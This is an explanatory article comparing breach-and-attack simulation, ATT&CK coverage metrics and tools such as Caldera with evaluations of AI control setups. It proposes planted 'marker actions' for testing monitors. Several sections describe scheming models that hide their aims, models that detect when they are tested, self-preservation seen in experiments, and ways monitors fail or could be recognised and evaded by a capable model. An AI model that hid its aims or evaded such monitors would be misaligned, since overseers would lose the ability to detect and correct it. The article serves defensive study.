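# Testing AI Control Setups with Breach-and-Attack Simulation

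## What is a breach-and-attack simulation, and what is an AI control setup?

A breach-and-attack simulation (BAS) is a security test in which software automatically runs known attack actions against an organisation's live defences. It runs them the same way each time, so that the security team can see which actions the defences block, which they log and which set off an alert. An AI control setup consists of the permissions, monitoring, review and response that operators put around an AI model to keep it from doing serious harm, even if the model is working against them. BAS comes from corporate network security and AI control from AI safety research, but in both fields the people who build a defence have to find out whether it works before a real opponent attacks it.

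### Five ways to test a network's defences

Vendors and practitioners use the names of security tests loosely, but the main tests differ in who acts, what the testers fix in advance, and what they measure.

| Method | Who acts | What the testers fix in advance | What they measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scanning | A program that probes machines | A database of known weaknesses | Which machines match an entry in the database |
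| Penetration testing | Skilled people, usually with automated tools | Scope, rules and goals, but not the route | Which weaknesses they can exploit, and how much access follows |
| Red teaming | People playing an attacker | The objective | Whether they reach it unnoticed, and what damage would result |
| Adversary emulation | People or software | The documented behaviour of a particular attacker | Whether the defenders detect or stop that behaviour |
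| Breach-and-attack simulation | Software | A library of known attack actions and scenarios | Which actions the defences block, log and alert on |

A vulnerability scanner mostly works by identifying the operating system and main applications on each machine and matching them against a list of known vulnerabilities, as Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008) describe in *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). This finds missing patches and outdated software quickly, but it treats each weakness separately. Several low-risk flaws can add up to a serious one, so a scanner that rates each of them "low" can leave the assessor falsely confident. A scan also doesn't show whether anyone would notice an intruder.

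Penetration testers go further and exploit the weaknesses. They imitate real attacks, and most of their tests look for combinations of flaws that together give more access than any single flaw would. NIST's glossary page *penetration testing* gives seven official definitions, three of which mention the specific constraints under which assessors work. Those constraints and the test's goals are set during planning, but the route is left open. In the scheme that Scarfone and colleagues lay out, each successful attack sends the testers back to look for new targets. Testers can also learn something about how alert the defenders are, but the main purpose is to show how far an attacker could get. The work takes a lot of skilled labour, and it can damage the systems under test.

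Red teaming and adversary emulation are harder to separate. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018), a design paper from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, distinguishes them by their use of threat intelligence, meaning what investigators have learned about particular attackers. An emulation team uses that intelligence to behave like a specific adversary. By this definition, a red team works without it and tries to reach an objective undetected by whatever means its members can think of. Schneider, in the IBM explainer *What is breach and attack simulation?*, however, describes red-team exercises as using the tactics of real-world attackers. MITRE's distinction is more useful for comparing tests because it depends on what the testers have fixed. A red team that is free to choose its methods can surprise the defenders, but the next team will do something different.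 An emulation team gives up that surprise so that it can repeat the test.

*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) treats emulation as a measuring instrument because it is repeatable. The testers write the plan first, run it identically against each configuration and score what the defences produced. Without these steps, an exercise provides only anecdotal evidence. Damodaran and Rowe (2025), in *Automated Repeatable Adversary Threat Emulation with Effects Language (EL)*, say that automated emulation should reproduce the attacker's actions, their relative order and the state of the system as closely as possible. *Bounty Hunter* (2025), which presents a planning method for automated emulation, describes emulation as a complement to scanning and penetration testing, which usually have a narrow scope.

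In BAS, software carries out the attack instead of people. In Schneider's account, a user picks an attack scenario from a dashboard, small programs placed inside the network try to carry it out, and the platform reports how the security measures performed. The scenarios usually chain several actions together because, as O'Reilly's *Breach and Attack Simulation*, a book chapter for security teams, explains, attackers never rely on one technique from start to finish. Schneider also points out that a BAS tool can use passwords and inside knowledge that an outside attacker might lack, so it can simulate attacks by insiders as well as intruders. This is relevant to AI control because an AI model working inside a company is closer to an insider.

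BAS and adversary emulation differ in emphasis. Emulation is named for copying a particular attacker's behaviour, and BAS for using software to do the copying repeatedly, without a human operator. A product that replays a known group's documented campaign fits both terms. Automation alone does not make a tool BAS. Damodaran and Rowe distinguish tools that replay a known attacker from tools that play an unknown one and can use any technique that works, and they count the second kind as automated penetration testing. Product labels are a poor guide to these distinctions. *COHORT* (2026), which describes a research system for hardening networks against replayed attacks, sorts commercial tools into three overlapping categories and places the company XM Cyber under attack-path and exposure management, while Schneider lists it as a BAS provider.

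Two further terms describe how an organisation arranges a test, and they can apply to several of the methods above. In an assumed-breach exercise, the attacking team starts with a foothold inside the network, and the organisation checks what the team can reach from there and whether anyone notices. Scarfone and colleagues describe the same idea as internal testing, in which assessors act as a trusted insider or an attacker already past the perimeter, with access ranging from an ordinary user's to an administrator's. In purple teaming, the attackers (the red team) and the defenders (the blue team) share what they see during the test and improve the defences together.

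### ATT&CK: why, how, and exactly how

Testers who want to copy real attackers need a common vocabulary for what attackers do. Most use ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of observed attacker behaviour. It grew out of FMX, a research programme that MITRE ran from 2010 on a live part of its own corporate network, where one team imitated known intruders and another tried to spot them. The researchers assumed that the intruder was already inside. Strom and colleagues report that the main measure of success was how well the defenders detected documented adversary behaviour, so the researchers needed a list of that behaviour. They drew up the first version in 2013 and published it in 2015 with 96 techniques. By April 2026, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the part covering company networks had grown to 222 techniques and 475 sub-techniques under 15 tactics.

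The catalogue has three levels. A tactic is the attacker's reason for doing something, a technique is the way of doing it, and a procedure is the exact implementation that some attacker used. (Sub-techniques are finer divisions of a technique.)

An everyday administrative chore shows how the levels fit together. Windows computers keep event logs, running records of what has happened on the machine, and Microsoft supplies a small tool called wevtutil that can empty them. An administrator might do that on a test machine before a fresh trial. An intruder might do it to hide. MITRE's *Indicator Removal* (2020), the catalogue entry for this behaviour, breaks the intruder's case down as follows:

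- The tactic is avoiding detection. The entry long stood under a heading called Defense Evasion, which MITRE split in April 2026 into Stealth and Defense Impairment.
- The technique is Indicator Removal, and the sub-technique is Clear Windows Event Logs.
- One procedure is that of the hacking group known as APT28, which has used wevtutil to clear the System and Security logs.

When someone clears a log, Windows records this as a new event. A BAS tool can therefore safely run the log-clearing command on a spare machine, and the security team can check whether the event reached its monitoring system and triggered an alert. This tests only one procedure, but an attacker can also clear logs through a graphical menu, with a scripting language or by deleting the files, which complicates any claim to have covered a given percentage of techniques.

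The example also bears on AI models. The administrator and the intruder use the same tool, type the same command and leave the same trace. They differ only in purpose, which logs don't record. MITRE sensibly advises treating a cleared log as suspicious because logs are rarely cleared in normal operation, but that reasoning is weaker when the suspect's ordinary job includes the suspicious act.

Real attacks combine many such actions in sequence. A survey by Al-Sada, Sadighian and Oligeri (2023), also titled *MITRE ATT&CK*, traces the WannaCry ransomware through eight tactics, from running its code on a machine to encrypting the victim's data. In security, an attack path is a sequence of this kind, from a starting position to a goal.

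ATT&CK draws mainly on public threat intelligence and incident reports, according to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, so its contents depend on what investigators have seen and published. MITRE keeps the catalogue current. Version 20, introduced in the October *Updates* (2026), added techniques that target or use AI, and the record of an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. Strom and colleagues describe the catalogue's focus as external adversaries who break into a network and operate there. A model that a company has installed and given a password does not fit that description well.

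### What surrounds a model at work

Suppose a company has an AI model maintain its billing software. The model can read the code and propose changes, but it cannot release a new version, see customers' card numbers or alter its own permissions. A logging service, which the model cannot edit, records every command the model runs and every file it opens. A monitor, which may be a simple filter or another AI model, checks each action and lets most through. Doubtful actions wait for a reviewer, perhaps an engineer on the billing team, who can approve them, refuse them or investigate what the model was doing. Someone on duty has the authority and the means to stop the model, revoke its passwords and undo its recent work.

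That is an AI control setup, and little of it is unusual. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (lead writers Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, notes that conventional monitoring of AI systems often resembles techniques from cybersecurity and content moderation. Its companion report on AI agents, models that act on other systems as well as producing text, lists ten principles for managing them. Four closely match the billing example: least privilege (no more access than the task needs), auditability, interruptibility and human oversight. Monitors can watch more than commands. The *Consensus* lists a system's inputs and outputs, the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer, and the model's internal computations.

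A control setup can fail through any of its parts, including those that monitor the others. According to the same document, nearly all the most advanced AI systems have some monitoring and means of intervention, but these vary in rigour, and monitors are imperfect and open to attack. Developers also increasingly use AI to oversee AI inside their own companies, and nobody has verified that the overseeing model is trustworthy.

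The word "control" causes some confusion because its meaning varies by field. To a security team, a control is a single safeguard, such as a firewall or an email filter. To engineers, control means using feedback to keep a running system at its target, as a thermostat does. AI safety researchers use the word for the whole system of safeguards around a model, which is meant to work even if the model resists.

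A firewall keeps strangers out of a network, and the company loses nothing by blocking them. An AI control setup restricts a model that its operators deployed to do useful work. They could make the billing model perfectly safe by switching it off, or nearly so by having an engineer check every line, but either way they would lose most of its benefit. A test of a control setup therefore has to measure useful work and reviewers' time as well as harm prevented.

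### Planning for a scheming model

A scheming model pursues aims its operators would reject and hides that it is doing so. Operators don't have to believe they have such a model to plan for one. They assume it is scheming in order to set the standard their defence has to meet. Similarly, banks require two signatures on a large transfer without accusing the clerk of theft, and the researchers at FMX assumed an intruder in MITRE's network because that was a useful test.

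The main reason for making it is that testing has limits. A trustworthy model and a scheming model that is waiting for a better moment could behave identically in every test their developers run. Casper and Mindermann report that models can now often detect when someone is testing them, which makes good results less reassuring. Fattahi (2026) notes the same problem in a summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment backed by over 30 countries. Security testers face a similar problem. Scarfone and colleagues judged that a covert test gives a better picture of everyday security, since staff who know about a test are more alert than usual. In AI testing, though, the model under suspicion may change its behaviour, rather than the defenders.

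There is less direct evidence about scheming. According to Casper and Mindermann, behaviour that undermines control, such as attempts at self-preservation, has appeared in controlled experiments under specific circumstances, and they call it a possible early warning. These experiments show that a model can behave this way, but not that a particular deployed model is doing so. Experts also disagree about the larger danger that an AI system might end up operating beyond anyone's control. Some find it implausible and others think it likely enough to matter, according to a summary of the *International AI Safety Report* by ASIS, the association of security professionals. According to the same summary, this outcome is more likely if a system's goals conflict with those of the people who build and use it. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, lists abilities from the report that such scenarios depend on,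 including evading oversight and carrying out long-term plans.

Most of an AI control setup is useful even if no model is scheming, which partly answers the fair objection that it is a lot of machinery for an opponent that may not exist. Tight permissions and good logs also limit the damage when a model makes a mistake or an outsider tricks it into misbehaving. Assuming that a model is scheming mainly adds work to the testing, because a monitor that catches mistakes may do badly against a model that is trying to look normal. A concern that is harder to dismiss, raised by Casper and Mindermann, is that better oversight could encourage developers to build systems more capable than people can reliably monitor.

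A control evaluation tests an AI control setup by treating the model as an adversary. People, or a model following their instructions, play the part of a scheming model inside the setup, and the evaluators measure how often harmful actions get through and how much useful work still gets done. Evaluators can use the results in a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low.

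Breach-and-attack simulation and AI control evaluations both test a defence against a stand-in for the real attacker, so their results are only as good as the imitation. Security testers can copy years of recorded intrusions, while control evaluators have mostly laboratory behaviour and their own imagination to draw on. Security testers also often keep the attacker's behaviour fixed on purpose. The design in *COHORT* replays the same scripted attacker before and after a change to the network, so that any difference comes from the change. It leaves out adaptive adversaries, which alter their behaviour in response to the defence they meet, and a capable scheming model might well adapt in this way. So which of the security field's methods and measures carry over to AI control, and which depend on the attacker's behaviour being fixed?

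## How does a simulated attack run, and what does it record?

A simulated attack produces two records. The attacking software logs each action it took, with the time, machine and result, and the defences keep their own logs and alerts. The test result comes from comparing the two records, and most steps in a run help make that comparison reliable.

Atomic Red Team, a free library from the security company Red Canary, contains short tests that each perform a single attack action. Caldera, a free platform from MITRE, can link actions into a longer attack. MITRE uses both of the field's terms to describe Caldera, calling it an adversary emulation platform for running "autonomous breach-and-attack simulation exercises".

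### One run from start to finish

The tester first chooses what to run. In Atomic Red Team, the tester picks a technique and an operating system, such as clearing the event logs on a Windows machine. In Caldera, the tester picks an adversary profile, which MITRE's *Basic Usage* guide describes as an ordered list of actions with an optional objective. The tester also picks the target machines and can set rules that limit the attack, for example to one range of network addresses.

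The tester next checks that the action can work at all. Clearing Windows logs requires administrator rights, so the command fails if the test account lacks them, and a careless tester will mistake that failure for a block by the defences. In *Invoke-Atomic leaves the nest*, Donohue describes a test that fails because the machine lacks a required program. Invoke-Atomic, which runs Atomic Red Team's tests, can check for such prerequisites and install any that are missing, after which the same test succeeds.

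In a longer attack, the software has to check preconditions more than once. Damodaran and Rowe distinguish three kinds of precondition, which depend on an earlier action's success, the state of the target system, or outside circumstances such as the time of day. They want the software to check just before each action, because a defender may have undone an earlier step, for example by deleting a planted file.

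Then the software executes the action. Both tools let testers set a time limit so that a hung command doesn't hold up the run. Caldera also has a manual mode in which a person approves or discards each command. Velociraptor, an open-source project whose software can also run atomic tests, tells users to get permission first and to use a test machine built like the organisation's real ones. Testers can attack the live network, but Damodaran and Rowe think they are more likely to use a purpose-built copy, since an attack can disrupt daily work. In the *Automated Adversary Emulation Platform* pages, MITRE strongly recommends keeping the Caldera server on a secure network and off the internet, because it has only basic security features.

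Like safety measures, changes to antivirus software can make a test less realistic. Common antivirus software detects and blocks Caldera's default attack programs, so, as *Bounty Hunter* acknowledges, testers have to disable it or add exceptions. That may be acceptable in a training exercise, but in a test of the defences, the organisation has switched off one of the things it wanted to measure, and the result applies only to the remaining defences.

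After the action, the tester collects the attack tool's record and the defenders' logs. Caldera shows each command, its status and the text it returned, and MITRE's *Operation Results* page describes reports that testers can export for analysis. Invoke-Atomic writes its executions to a spreadsheet file for comparison with the detection logs. The defenders' logs take more work to collect because the evidence is spread over many systems. For *CTI-REALM*, a Microsoft benchmark that scores AI agents on writing detection rules, Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues (2026) ran attacks on an isolated part of Microsoft's cloud and gathered 12 log sources, each covering one to three days and mixing traces of the attack with ordinary activity. Testers also need to know what their own tool deletes. By default, a newly installed Caldera agent (the small program that carries out commands on a target machine)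 clears the machine's command history, as a real intruder might, so testers who planned to use that history as evidence lose it before the first action.

The tester now matches each action to its traces by time, machine and command. A missing alert shows that the defence missed an action only if the action ran. Damodaran and Rowe therefore ask for a "proof of attack", a chronological trace of which commands ran, where, and whether they succeeded. A command can finish without an error message and still fail, so in the log-clearing test the tester should check whether the log is empty. Matching can also make an action look detected when an alert in the right minute had an unrelated cause.

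Cleaning up returns the machine to its earlier state. Caldera runs its clean-up commands in reverse order, undoing the last change first, and many atomic tests include their own clean-up command. Commands can't undo every action. If an attack clears a log, for example, the tester has to restore the machine from a saved copy to get the entries back. Damodaran and Rowe leave restoration to a process separate from the automated attack, because they expect people to trust the restored system more that way.

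Finally, the team changes something, perhaps a detection rule or a permission, and runs the same attack again. Automation is most useful here, but only if the earlier steps were done correctly. If the first run failed because a program was missing and the second run had it, the defence will seem to have got worse, even though the difference came from the test.

### Single actions and chains

An atomic test takes less than five minutes to run, according to Red Canary's *Test your endpoint and identity security with open source tools*. The result is easy to interpret because if one command should produce one log entry and doesn't, the team knows where to look. The library's main purpose, according to Red Canary's *Atomic Red Team* (2024), is to find out whether monitoring tools produce data that helps identify an attacker's behaviour. It covers 14 of ATT&CK's 15 tactics, according to *Bounty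 Hunter*, but has no component that plans what to do next.

When an action returns something useful, such as a user name, Caldera can store it as a "fact" and insert it into later commands. Facts therefore carry at least pieces of information from one action to the next, although Damodaran and Rowe write that they know of no open-source tool that feeds one action's results into the next. A module called the planner decides which action comes next. The default planner works through the profile in order, while a more elaborate one estimates which actions lead towards a rewarded goal. The platform has a library of over 1,700 actions, nearly all for use after the break-in. Some come from Atomic Red Team, through a plugin that MITRE includes by default, so an Atomic Red Team test and a step in a Caldera attack can be the same command.

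A chain of attack steps can show whether defenders connect several mildly suspicious events, which no single test can. But if the defences block the second of ten steps and the attack has no way round, the other eight never run, and the team learns nothing about its defences against them. Ten separate tests would have covered every step. Single actions are therefore better for scoring each safeguard, and a chain is better for learning how an intrusion would unfold. It makes sense to do both, starting with the single actions, because a chain is hard to interpret when nobody knows whether the individual detections work.

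### Repeating, varying and replaying an attack

Recent research has improved three parts of this cycle: repeating a complicated attack exactly, varying it on purpose, and using it to compare a network before and after a change.

In Damodaran and Rowe's Effects Language (EL), a tester draws the attack as a diagram of connected steps, and the software executes the diagram directly. Each step has a condition that the software monitors in real time and an action to take when the condition holds. A step can wait for all the branches leading to it or for any one of them. If a step times out, the attack can continue along another branch. The software also records each step in a trace, along with the evidence that triggered it, such as the output of the previous command.

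The pair prove that an EL attack always reaches its goal in finite time if the diagram contains a route to the goal, has no endless loops or time limits, and every condition eventually comes true. A working defence stops some condition from coming true, so the theorem doesn't predict that attacks succeed. It does help diagnose stalled runs, because it implies that the cause lies in the plan or the system under attack rather than in EL's rules for moving from step to step.

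They tried the language on MITRE's published emulation of Wizard Spider, a Russia-based criminal group. The first run, from reading the intelligence to publishing the report, took 15.75 months with EL instead of 17. The saving was only 7% because coding the attack took longer. Repeating the finished emulation took 2.95 months instead of seven, or 58% less. The reported labour saving of 63% comes from adding up the people assigned to each task, 16 without EL and six with it. Multiplying people by months gives a larger drop, from 28 person-months to about five, four of which go on writing the report. These figures describe one team and one scenario, but it is plausible that automation takes effort up front and saves effort with each repetition.

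Exact repetition has a drawback, which is that defenders learn the script. The planner in *Bounty Hunter*, an add-on for Caldera, can vary the attack instead. It knows what information each action needs and what information it yields, and links the two. It then scores each action by adding the action's own reward to a discounted share of the best score among the actions it makes possible:

F(a) = r(a) + g × max F(next)

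Suppose sending a sensitive folder out of the network is the goal and has a reward of 1,000, every other action has a reward of 1, and the discount g is 0.4. Compressing the folder, one step before sending it, scores 1 + 0.4 × 1,000 = 401. Finding the folder, two steps before sending it, scores 1 + 0.4 × 401, or about 161. In its fixed mode, the planner always takes the highest-scoring action whose prerequisites are met, so it finds the folder, compresses it and sends it. In its random mode, it picks actions with probability proportional to their scores.

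In 1,000 random runs against a test network, the planner produced 999 different sequences. Raising the goal's reward to 10,000 made the planner pursue the goal more directly and cut the number to 628. These totals overstate how much the attacks varied. The goal needed only four actions, one of which had two versions and two of which could swap places, so just four sequences contained no unnecessary actions. Nearly all the rest differed in the irrelevant actions mixed in, and the average run in the first experiment had more than 15 actions. The irrelevant actions are still useful for training people to spot an attack among unrelated activity. Testers can also fix the random seed to reproduce a sequence, which a fair comparison of two defences requires. The planner tries something else when an action fails, but it draws on a library that people wrote in advance, and it doesn't study the defenders.

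*COHORT* tests defensive changes to a network by repeating an attack. Several AI agents read the report of a Caldera attack, propose a change, turn it into real device commands and review it. The system then replays the same attack on an emulated network and compares the share of attack steps that succeed before and after the change. The change counts as a success if that share falls and the compromised machine can still reach both the local network and the internet. The second condition means that simply disconnecting everything doesn't count.

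Across 1,782 attempts, on three network layouts and against four kinds of attack, the full team of agents succeeded 46.7% of the time. The rate was 38.6% without the review loop and 10.7% when a single agent did all the jobs. All of these setups used GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, so the rates don't show what the best current systems could do. The rates also somewhat overstate how well the changes work, because blocking one step counts the same as blocking the whole attack. When the system kept successful changes and added new ones to them, the share of attack steps that succeeded fell by about 52 percentage points and then stopped falling.

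Among the changes, restrictions on individual machines, such as tighter file permissions, worked in 63.3% of 341 attempts, while traffic filters on network devices worked in only 5.8% of 139. The failed filters were mostly valid and followed good practice, but they were at the wrong point in the network or came after an earlier rule that had let the traffic through. A reviewer reading the configuration could easily have approved them, and only replaying the attack showed that they did nothing.

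Using a fixed attack makes the comparison fair, but it also lets a defence overfit to that attack. The agent that proposes defences reads the record of the same attack that is later used to score them. Some machine-level changes failed because they were too narrow, disabling one program when the attacker had another that did the same job. A defence that removed every program in the attack script would pass the test, but an attacker with one more program would still get through. *COHORT* leaves out both adaptive adversaries and insiders.

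### A hundred test actions

The studies above score different things. *COHORT* counts attack steps that succeed, while Atomic Red Team's users mostly look for log entries. The choice of measure can change the result a lot. Suppose a security team attempts 100 test actions, one at a time, and the defences block 30. Of the 70 that run, 60 appear in the logs and 35 raise an alert. The team investigates 20 and stops 12 before they do any harm.

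| Stage | Actions | Out of | Rate at this stage | Share of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked at once | 30 | 100 attempted | 30% | 30% |
| Logged | 60 | 70 that ran | 86% | 60% |
| Raised an alert | 35 | 60 logged | 58% | 35% |
| Investigated | 20 | 35 alerts | 57% | 20% |
| Stopped in time | 12 | 20 investigated | 60% | 12% |

Different figures can correctly describe the same defence on the same day. The head of security could add the 30 blocked actions to the 12 stopped later and report that the defence stopped 42% of the 100 attacks. The firm that sold the logging software could report that its software logged 86% of the actions that ran (60 out of 70). A critic could report that the team stopped only 17% of actions once they had started (12 out of 70).

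Counting the failures at each stage is more helpful than choosing among these percentages. Of the 58 actions that ran to completion, ten left no log entry, 25 left an entry but raised no alert, 15 raised an alert that nobody investigated, and eight were investigated too late. The team already logged 60 of the 70 actions, so better logging would add little. If it logged all 70 and every later rate stayed the same, it would stop 14 instead of 12. If instead every action it already logged raised an alert, and the later rates stayed the same, it would stop about 21.

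That second estimate is optimistic because it assumes that investigators who receive 60 alerts instead of 35 would look into 34 cases instead of 20 without slowing down. In practice, the stages depend on one another, which is a good reason to rerun the whole test after improving one of them.

The example also shows how a missed precondition can inflate the headline figure. Suppose ten of the 30 "blocked" actions really failed because the test machine lacked some program. Those ten should drop out of the test, which leaves 20 blocked and 12 stopped out of 90, or 36%. That is six points lower than before, with the same defence.

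### Marker actions in an AI control setup

An AI control setup like the one around the billing model has the same stages, from the permissions that block an action to the person who can shut the model down. Any stage can break without anyone noticing. An update might rename a log field, so that the monitor's filter no longer matches anything. The alerts would stop, and the model would seem well behaved to the people watching.

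Operators could guard against this with marker actions, which are harmless actions that they plant in the model's activity with a unique label so they can recognise them afterwards. One marker might be an attempt to open a decoy file of invented card numbers, and another might be a request to change the model's own permissions, aimed at a dummy setting that does nothing. For each marker, the operators write down beforehand what should happen. For example, the logging service should record the attempt, the monitor should flag it within a minute, the case should reach a reviewer within ten minutes, and the person on duty should suspend the session. The operators run the markers after every change to the model, its tools, the monitor or the staff rota. Software engineers call this a regression test, a check that what used to work still does.

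Most of the run cycle carries over with little change. The operators first confirm that the decoy exists and that the model's account can reach the safeguard under test. They then follow the marker's label through each system and record the time at every stage. Afterwards they close the reviewer's case, restore the model's access and mark the entries as a test so nobody later mistakes them for a real incident. A shutdown test is best done on a spare copy of the system. It should end with a check that the model can restart and do its billing work, much as *COHORT* checks that a hardened network still carries traffic.

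Operators also have to choose whether software or the model performs the marker action. Software can insert the action directly into the stream of commands that the model sends to its tools. This is easy to repeat exactly, but it bypasses the model and any monitoring of its written reasoning. Instructing the model to perform the action tests the whole path, but the model may refuse or do something slightly different. A refusal doesn't show that the control setup blocked the action, so it belongs with the tests that failed because a program was missing. For routine checks after an update, direct insertion seems the better default, with a few instructed runs to cover the parts it misses.

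The evidence for markers comes from the tools and studies above, which were designed for networks, not AI agents. The best argument for markers is *COHORT*'s traffic filters, which looked right on inspection but had no effect in operation. There is no obvious reason why permissions and monitors around an AI model couldn't fail in the same way.

However, markers only test whether the parts of the control setup work together. They are conspicuous by design, so a monitor that flags an attempt to open a decoy file may still miss a harmful change to the billing code that resembles many legitimate ones. If the operators write a rule that looks for the marker's label, the test covers only the path from the alert onwards and doesn't measure the monitor's judgement. Repeated use can also lead operators to fit the defence to the test, and a capable opponent could learn to tell markers from real opportunities.

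A failed marker is much stronger evidence than a passed one. If the logging service loses an action that the operators planted and were looking for, it could also lose a scheming model's action on the same route, however good the monitor is. If every marker arrives on time, the operators know that an alert would reach someone who can act on it, but not how often a model trying to avoid alerts would trigger one.

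## What does a percentage of attack techniques covered measure?

Marker actions show whether an alert would get through, but not how many kinds of attack would raise one. Security teams usually summarise that breadth as technique coverage, the share of catalogued techniques for which a defence has a detection or passes a test:

technique coverage = covered techniques ÷ techniques in the catalogue

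Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024), in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, cite a 2020 survey in which 57% of security professionals used the ATT&CK catalogue to judge how well their security products worked. They also found 19 vendors that had used the catalogue in their advertising. Staff at a company that assesses cyber risk told the researchers that customers often read 90% coverage as "90% secure". Whether that reading could be right depends on what the numerator and denominator count.

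### Four meanings of "covered"

A security team might count a technique as covered when any of these is true:

- A detection rule labelled with that technique exists.
- The organisation's systems log the data that such a rule would need.
- An alert fires when someone performs the technique.
- The defences stop the technique before it does harm.

The team can establish the first two from its files, but the last two require a test such as a BAS run. As *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* points out, a detector can't find what the systems don't record, so a count of rules may include some that will never fire because the logs they read don't exist.

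The percentage can vary widely depending on whether "covered" means prevented, logged or alerted on. Picus Security, which sells BAS software, analysed more than 338 million simulated attacks that its customers ran on live systems in the first half of 2026. The defences prevented 69% of them, logged 58% and raised alerts for 14% (Mitchell, 2026, *Picus report finds gaps in post-compromise defence*). These are shares of simulated attacks, not of techniques, and Picus has a commercial interest in showing that defences need testing.

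The results differ more for exfiltration, the tactic of sending stolen data out of a network. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) grades detection coverage by the average number of data sources that ATT&CK lists for each technique. Exfiltration averages five, which it grades as "Strong". In the Picus simulations, the defences prevented only 7% of exfiltration attempts. The two results are compatible because the healthcare study counts places where evidence could appear, while Picus counts failed attempts. But a hospital manager who read "strong coverage of exfiltration" would probably expect the defences to prevent more than 7% of attempts.

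The denominator varies too. The version of ATT&CK that Virkud and colleagues used had 191 techniques, and by April 2026 the catalogue had 222. A product that detected the same 105 techniques throughout would drop from 55% to 47% coverage, assuming MITRE kept all 105 in the catalogue. Counting sub-techniques would also change the percentage.

Some measures use a different denominator. *An investigation of security controls and MITRE ATT&CK techniques* (Rahman and Williams, 2022) defines a safeguard's tactic coverage as the share of a tactic's techniques that the safeguard mitigates, and its adversary coverage as the share of known attackers for whom it mitigates at least one technique. Adversary coverage is a generous measure, because an attacker who uses ten techniques counts as covered even if the safeguard mitigates only one.

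### Counting the rules

Virkud and colleagues used the first meaning, the existence of a labelled rule. In October 2022 they copied the detection rules from three commercial products, Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic, and from Sigma, a public collection to which practitioners contribute. They counted a technique as covered if at least one rule carried its label. They then removed the rules that the vendors had scored as low or medium risk.

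| Rule set | Labelled rules | Techniques covered (of 191) | Coverage | Medium-risk rules and above | High-risk rules and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 867 | 105 | 55% | no risk scores | no risk scores |
| Splunk | 911 | 100 | 52% | 43% | 25% |
| Elastic | 473 | 92 | 48% | 42% | 26% |
| Sigma | 2,195 | 151 | 79% | – | – |

A risk score combines the likelihood that an alert is real with the damage the attack could do, and analysts tend to look at high scores first. About half of Splunk's and Elastic's coverage therefore came from rules whose alerts analysts might check last. The size of the drop depends on which score is used. Carbon Black rates only severity, and its coverage fell no lower than 46% when the researchers kept just the high-severity rules. Splunk's coverage also fell no lower than 46% when they filtered by confidence instead of risk. A low-risk rule can still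 help an analyst who is already investigating something.

Every covered technique also counts equally toward the percentage, however many rules it has. Carbon Black had 142 rules for one technique, running malicious code through trusted system programs, while each product had only one rule for roughly one technique in ten. One Carbon Black rule, labeled Indicator Removal, detects the log-clearing command from the earlier example, with exceptions for some legitimate uses. That rule alone would be enough for the whole technique to count as covered, including all the ways of removing traces that don't involve wevtutil.

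None of the three commercial products had a rule for 53 of the techniques, or 28% of the catalogue. Three researchers read MITRE's description of each of these techniques and agreed on one or more likely reasons for the gap. They judged that 21 had no effective detection method, and MITRE itself warned of this for 14 of them. Thirteen target equipment other than the individual computers that these products monitor. Nine depend on services particular to each customer, and for nine more MITRE's detection advice was too vague to turn into a rule. Eight take place on third-party platforms, such as when an attacker studies a company's social media pages. Most of the remaining reasons involve hardware, removable drives or the need to connect a series of events, and the researchers could not explain two of the gaps. The vendors did not give their reasons, so these are inferences, but most are plausible.

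The 53 techniques also make 100% a poor target. A vendor could write a rule for a technique that looks almost the same as normal work, which would raise its score by half a percentage point but send its customers' analysts a stream of false alarms. If the denominator excluded the 53 techniques, the same products would score 76%, 72% and 67%. Those scores might compare the products more fairly, but customers would still need to know that attackers can use the excluded techniques.

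### Disagreement over labels

Comparing two products' coverage only makes sense if their vendors use the labels in the same way. Virkud and colleagues found 37 threats, such as a piece of malware or a hacking group, that were named in the rules of at least two of the commercial products. For 19 of the 37, no two products had any technique labels in common, and the labels matched completely for only one threat. The three products' rules for FIN7, a criminal group, had 14 technique labels in total, and none of them appeared in more than one product.

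Some of this disagreement is reasonable, because a hacking group does many things and two vendors may have written rules for different ones. But the researchers also found different labels on rules that detect nearly the same behaviour. Elastic and Splunk each had a rule for suspicious use of a standard program that looks up internet addresses, and the two rules differed by one search term. Elastic filed its rule under a technique for communicating with a compromised machine, while Splunk filed its own under a technique for stealing data. An analyst could draw different conclusions about the intruder's purpose depending on which product the company had bought.

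Products can label the same behaviour as different techniques, so the percentage covered can overstate how much detection a second product adds. The three commercial products together covered 138 techniques, or 72%, and a consultant might therefore advise a company that owns one of them to buy another. Some of the apparent gain would be new detection, and some would be the same detection under another name. When the researchers showed MITRE their results, one staff member argued that inconsistent labels may not be a problem and that the diversity could even be good. That is a fair defence of using ATT&CK to explain an alert, since an experienced analyst can read both labels and see the point of each, but it doesn't make the percentage a more accurate measure of detection.

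Newer work suggests that labelling is still difficult. *Beyond Single Reports* (2026) tested automated methods for assigning ATT&CK techniques to attack reports. A third of the misclassifications were between techniques with similar meanings. In *Multi-LLM Consensus Framework for Evaluating Banking-Sector NIDS Dataset Coverage of MITRE ATT&CK* (2026), four language models judged which of 68 techniques were covered by various network datasets. The study excluded 12 of the techniques because of disputes over whether the data covered them indirectly or not at all. Neither study examined the labels on detection rules, but both found similarly unclear boundaries between categories.

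### When rules narrow and the score stays the same

The 2022 figures are out of date because the products have all had four years to change. The Sigma collection had grown to 3,110 rules by April 2026, and its history shows how coverage can stay the same while detection gets weaker.

When a rule raises too many false alarms, an analyst often adds an exclusion that stops it from firing on a particular harmless program or account. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) traced these exclusions through nine years and 8,234 revisions of Sigma's rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran estimate that 87% of exclusions remain in force three years later.

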